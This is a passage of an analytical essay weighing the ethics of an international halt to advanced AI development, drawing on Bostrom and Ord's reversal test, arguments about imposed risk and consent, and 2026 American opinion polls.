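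The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would in effect set a cut-off date for AI, because its limit on computation applies only to new training runs. Training gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, took about five times as much computation as the limit would allow. If engineers worked out how to make a model of that size harder to misuse, they could not legally train it, while the old model stayed in use. This is new-source bias, and it could last a long time, since software doesn't wear out as cars do.

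The bias may be small in practice. Scher and colleagues expect training methods to improve before any treaty takes effect, so engineers might be able to build a safer replacement within the limit. Huber's belief that new products are mostly safer than old ones also applies poorly to AI. A newer model may be harder to trick into helping a criminal, but more useful to one who succeeds.

Huber's complaint has more force for dangers outside AI, which a halt would leave in place. Some of these dangers are new, and Bostrom expects the danger from other powerful technologies to grow. Huber also argued that the earlier officials regulate, the less they can know about what people will lose. His example was the campaign to ban vaccination about a century before he wrote. He doubted that the eventual eradication of smallpox had played much part in that debate.

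He thought early regulators also tend to overestimate dangers, because there are no victims to count yet. This is a fair warning about food additives, but it is less useful for extinction, because nobody would be left to count the victims and correct the estimate.

Scher and colleagues defend strict treatment of AI by comparing it with what governments already do. They write that governments, in the nuclear industry and elsewhere, demand stringent safeguards against dangers that are hundreds of times less likely than a 10 percent chance of extinction and would kill millions of times fewer people. Huber would be unlikely to accept nuclear rules as a yardstick, since he used them to show how harshly officials treat new risks. But the gap is so wide that even if nuclear rules were a thousand times too strict, AI would still deserve heavy safeguards, provided that the 10 percent figure is anywhere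 near right.

### Surprises on both sides

Hansson's better reason for singling out new risks was that untried things produce most of the surprises. This reason for caution gets stronger the further a system goes beyond anything people have tested, so it is weak for a chatbot slightly better than the last one and much stronger for a system that outperforms people at everything. Physicists who worried about a new accelerator could look at what cosmic rays had already done to the Earth, but there is no such record for anything more capable than humanity. Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure.

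A verified worldwide halt would be untried too. Governments have inspected nuclear sites and restricted exports, but they have never tried to find the world's advanced computer chips, check what the owners do with them and stop part of a research field in every country. The halt might last for decades, and nobody knows what it would do to relations between nuclear powers. By Hansson's criteria, the halt therefore deserves some suspicion. But most of its surprises would come from problems governments have long experience with, such as smuggling, secret laboratories and officials who abuse their powers. Building superhuman AI probably involves larger unknowns.

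New things can have unknown benefits as well as unknown harms. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes an imaginary tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as modern people. The tribe could not have foreseen most of what intelligence would bring, including literature and music. Supporters of the novelty baseline therefore have to explain why only the unknown harms count.

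They can answer that extinction is permanent, while people can take up a missed benefit later. But this answer relies on irreversibility, so novelty only indicates where irreversible surprises are likely and doesn't determine by itself which dangers count.

### Testing for attachment to the present

People may also be wary of new technology simply because they are attached to how things are. Bostrom and Ord describe a survey of two groups of electricity customers in California, one with much more reliable service than the other. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred what they had, and only 5.7 percent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group received. Among customers with unreliable service, 58.3 percent preferred to keep it, and only 5.8 percent would have paid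 more for the reliable service. This pattern is hard to explain without some bias towards the familiar, although some customers may have chosen their homes or appliances to suit their service.

Their *reversal test* is a way to look for this bias. People who think that increasing something would have bad consequences overall should ask whether decreasing it would be bad too. If they think so, they have to explain why the present amount is better than a little more or a little less. Most possible amounts are not the best one, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were. People who can't explain the coincidence have reason to suspect they are biased. Bostrom and Ord's main example is human intelligence. Critics who oppose raising it by safe medical means would rarely want to lower it, so they have to explain why the current level is ideal.

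For AI, the obvious quantity to test is the pace of progress. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in a survey of US adults from 17 to 23 February, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly, 2 percent too slowly and 19 percent at about the right pace, while 16 percent were not sure. The test challenges only the 19 percent who think the pace is about right. Supporters of a halt pass it easily because they think slower progress would be better and faster progress worse.

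People who favor the present pace have more to justify. That pace results from investment, the supply of chips and rivalry between companies, and nobody chose it because it was best for the world. It also keeps changing. Someone who called the pace about right both in February 2026, before the speed-up Amodei described, and in October would have to explain why the best pace had risen with the actual one.

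The test is less decisive for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord concede, because a wide range is more likely to contain the best value than a narrow one. A halt is a very large change, so someone who opposes both a halt and a doubling of the pace may reasonably believe that the best pace lies in between. Opposing both a 10 percent slowdown and a 10 percent speed-up would be more suspicious.

The test is harder for supporters of a halt if it is about how capable AI is rather than how fast it improves. They want capabilities to stop at today's level, and most don't propose going back to the models of 2022, so they have to explain why the best level happens to be the one developers had reached when the campaign for a halt began.

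### Transition costs and risk

One explanation is that change itself is disruptive. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the metric system, which few people doubt is better, though it is unclear whether the United States should switch to it. Likewise, withdrawing AI from a billion users would disrupt businesses that now depend on it. This explains why someone who wishes nobody had built today's models might still keep them, but not why the next model would be worse than the current one.

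Transition costs are also an argument against slowing down, since a halt would require inspections and a treaty. Bostrom and Ord reply to such arguments that these costs arise only once, whereas the benefits of a better arrangement are permanent. On that reasoning, the cost of setting up inspections counts heavily against a six-month pause but much less against a halt of several decades.

The explanation from risk is better. People have some experience with existing systems and none with more capable ones, so the present level is special because it is where the evidence runs out. Suppose today's AI is worth 10 to society and going back to older models would reduce that to 6. The next generation would be worth 14 if all goes well, but has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster worth −100. Its expected value is then

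0.9 × 14 − 0.1 × 100 = 2.6,

so stopping at 10 is better than moving in either direction, and there is no coincidence to explain.

The answer depends on the chance of disaster. If it is 1 percent, the next generation is worth almost 12.9 on average, and developers should go ahead. The two choices are equally good at about 3.5 percent. Bostrom and Ord argue more generally that uncertainty is a reason to keep things as they are only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains, and that an analyst has to count the dangers a change would reduce as well as those it would create. So the reply works only for people willing to estimate the danger, and the novelty baseline was supposed to make that estimate unnecessary.

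Someone could have given the same reply in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause. More capable models followed without a catastrophe. That is some evidence that steps of that size were safe, but weak evidence about a step to systems that people might be unable to control.

Bostrom and Ord's *double reversal test* is meant to cover transition costs and risk as well. In their thought experiment, a poison in the water supply causes mild brain damage, and scientists offset it with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which would leave people cleverer than they had ever been. Hardly anyone would add more poison to prevent this. Anyone who welcomes the result should have welcomed the therapy even without the poison.

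An AI version of the test could start with an earthquake that shuts down half the world's AI chip factories. Governments pay for new factories to keep progress at its old pace. When the damaged factories reopen, progress will speed up unless somebody closes the extra ones. People who supported the new factories and would now let every factory run have accepted faster progress, so they need a reason not to want it today. Supporters of a halt would have refused to pay for the new factories, so the test doesn't show that their position is inconsistent.

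In the thought experiment, "status quo" can mean either the current value of something or whatever happens if nobody intervenes. The present-state and present-trend baselines differ in much the same way.

Biases can favour new technology too. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas programme on the psychology of moral decisions, repeats Sunstein's psychological explanation of precaution. But it adds that opponents of regulation may be swayed by profits they can see now and neglect dangers that seem abstract. Finding a bias on one side therefore doesn't show that the other side is right.

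### Who imposes what on whom

Both reversal tests apply only to consequences, and Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that a difference between acting and allowing might matter separately. The baseline of imposed risk concerns that difference, and how it applies to a halt depends on who stops the work.

A developer that stops its own work imposes no new danger on anyone. Its investors may lose money, but they accepted that risk when they invested. Patients may go without a treatment that its next model would have helped find, but the developer has only stopped trying to help them. On this baseline, a developer that endangers people without their consent has a strong reason to stop.

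Stopping alone may not make anyone much safer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and a pause by one company would probably gain less time. They also report that Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, has suggested that he joined the race because it would happen without him. If it would, his company may add little to the total danger. But every company in the race could make the same argument, and together they create all of the danger. A right not to be exposed to risk would protect no one if each company could use the others as an excuse.

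A state that forbids developers to continue does more than withhold help, because it stops people who might have helped patients. It is like someone who stops a bystander from throwing a rope to a drowning swimmer. But the state could also resemble a police officer who blocks the narrow path, so that Foot's driver can't run over the walker and the five people drown. Most people would not say the officer killed the five, because the driver had no right to save them that way.

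If building more capable AI wrongs the people it endangers, a state that forbids it is like the officer. If the danger is negligible, or the people exposed to it have agreed, the state is more like someone who blocks a harmless rope. So the baseline supports a ban only after somebody has established that the development wrongfully imposes risk. That requires some estimate of the danger, because a right against every tiny risk would forbid ordinary activities such as making toast.

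The ban, too, would impose on others, including scientists who have no wish to build superintelligence, because Scher and colleagues propose restricting some machine learning research and using interviews and whistleblowers to detect violations. In a democracy, these scientists can at least campaign against the law and vote for its repeal.

People in other countries would have no such vote if states enforced a halt abroad. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council in charge would start with two members, the United States and China. The coalition could offer reluctant countries security and access to computing facilities for permitted uses. A government that joins for these benefits has agreed to the halt, but agreement under threat of sanctions counts for less. If the coalition attacked a data centre to disrupt a project, it would endanger people living nearby who have no part in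 building AI.

The country that carries on developing AI also imposes a risk on everyone else, so both sides fail the test, like the reactor and the coal plant that endangered the same poor district. The coalition could appeal to self-defence. Neighbours may break down a man's door to stop him lighting a fire that might burn down the street, but they may not demolish an occupied house to reach him unless the danger is very great. How much force the coalition may use likewise depends on how likely the disaster is and how many bystanders would suffer.

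### Patients who would have to wait

Patients might object that a halt harms them. This objection is clearest when a treatment already exists, as with drugs whose approval is delayed. Huber described the harm to patients who miss such drugs as "a very real price".

An AI halt would mostly delay treatments that nobody has invented yet, so governments would not be taking away treatments that patients have or could buy. A developer who stops is more accurately described as failing to help a patient than as harming her, even if she ends up worse off than she would have been. A scientist who retires early may also leave future patients worse off, but few people would say that retiring harms them. A state that stops the developer prevents others from helping the patient, which needs a stronger justification but still differs from making her ill.

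Some of AI's benefits would continue during a halt. Ethics Unwrapped lists vaccine development and protein modelling among AI's contributions so far, and researchers could keep using existing systems for such work. Patients would lose only what more capable systems would have added, though that could still be a great deal.

Calling the loss a failure to help makes it weigh less, but it doesn't make it disappear. Suppose a halt would prevent 300 deaths that developers would otherwise cause, on average, and leave 1,000 patients to die whom better AI would have saved. If causing a death is k times as bad as failing to prevent one, the halt is justified only if

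300 × k > 1,000,

which means that k must be greater than about 3.3. A strict filter would ignore the 1,000 patients however many there were. A version that merely gives them less weight is easier to accept, but officials can't apply it without estimating both numbers.

### Why a poll is not consent

Developers wouldn't be imposing a risk wrongfully if the people exposed to it had agreed to it, but using AI is not agreeing to that risk. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter has not accepted that its maker may build a system that could kill her, and avoiding chatbots would not protect her from such a system. People can enjoy a technology and dread where it is going, as the title of *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault 2026) suggests.

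Several polls in 2026 asked Americans more directly, including one by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. It interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly. The share was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 27 percent answered "about right" and 8 percent "too slow".

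People who say AI is developing "too fast" could want anything from a slight slowdown to a permanent ban. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, separated these views by giving adults four options for what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent chose to slow down. A headline from CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, updated on 18 September, similarly describes Americans as wanting to slow development but not stop it.

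The Quinnipiac poll also found that 73 percent were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86 percent would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 81 percent of respondents put safety ahead of staying at the forefront of innovation, while 14 percent put innovation first. These results show large majorities for caution, but not for a halt.

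Answers also depend on the wording. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys and finds more negative than positive views in every one. But many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one, as 37 percent did in a recent Pew survey, and consent shouldn't depend on whether that option is available.

Consent also requires people to know what they are agreeing to and to have thought about it. None of these questions was about whether people would accept a 5 percent chance of extinction in return for, for example, a cure for cancer, and many respondents may not have considered the matter closely. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27 percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6 percent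 of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Perhaps some of those who thought extinction likely think nothing can be done about it, but the answers don't look like a considered judgment about an acceptable risk.

Even a perfectly worded poll would have the same defect, because a majority can't consent for the minority. If 90 percent of a village agreed to live beside a dangerous factory, the factory would still impose a risk on the other 10 percent. American polls also leave out most of the people who would be exposed to the risk. Gault reports that Gallup found more fear for the future in wealthy countries with many daily AI users than elsewhere, so American opinion is a poor guide to opinion in the rest of the world.

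Polls are better evidence that people have not consented to the danger. A developer can't plausibly claim that the public has quietly accepted it when 64 percent of adults think AI is moving too fast. But the same polls don't show consent to a halt, since most respondents in the Quinnipiac poll did not choose one.

Elected governments have a better claim than pollsters to decide for their citizens, and they may decide differently. Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump has resisted slowing AI down because he fears China would gain an advantage. Labow found that 31 percent of adults approved of his handling of AI and 39 percent trusted neither party to do a good job with it. An American law allowing or stopping development would have more authority than any poll, but only over Americans. Congress can't accept a risk of extinction or give up future medicines on behalf of people in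 Kenya or Brazil.
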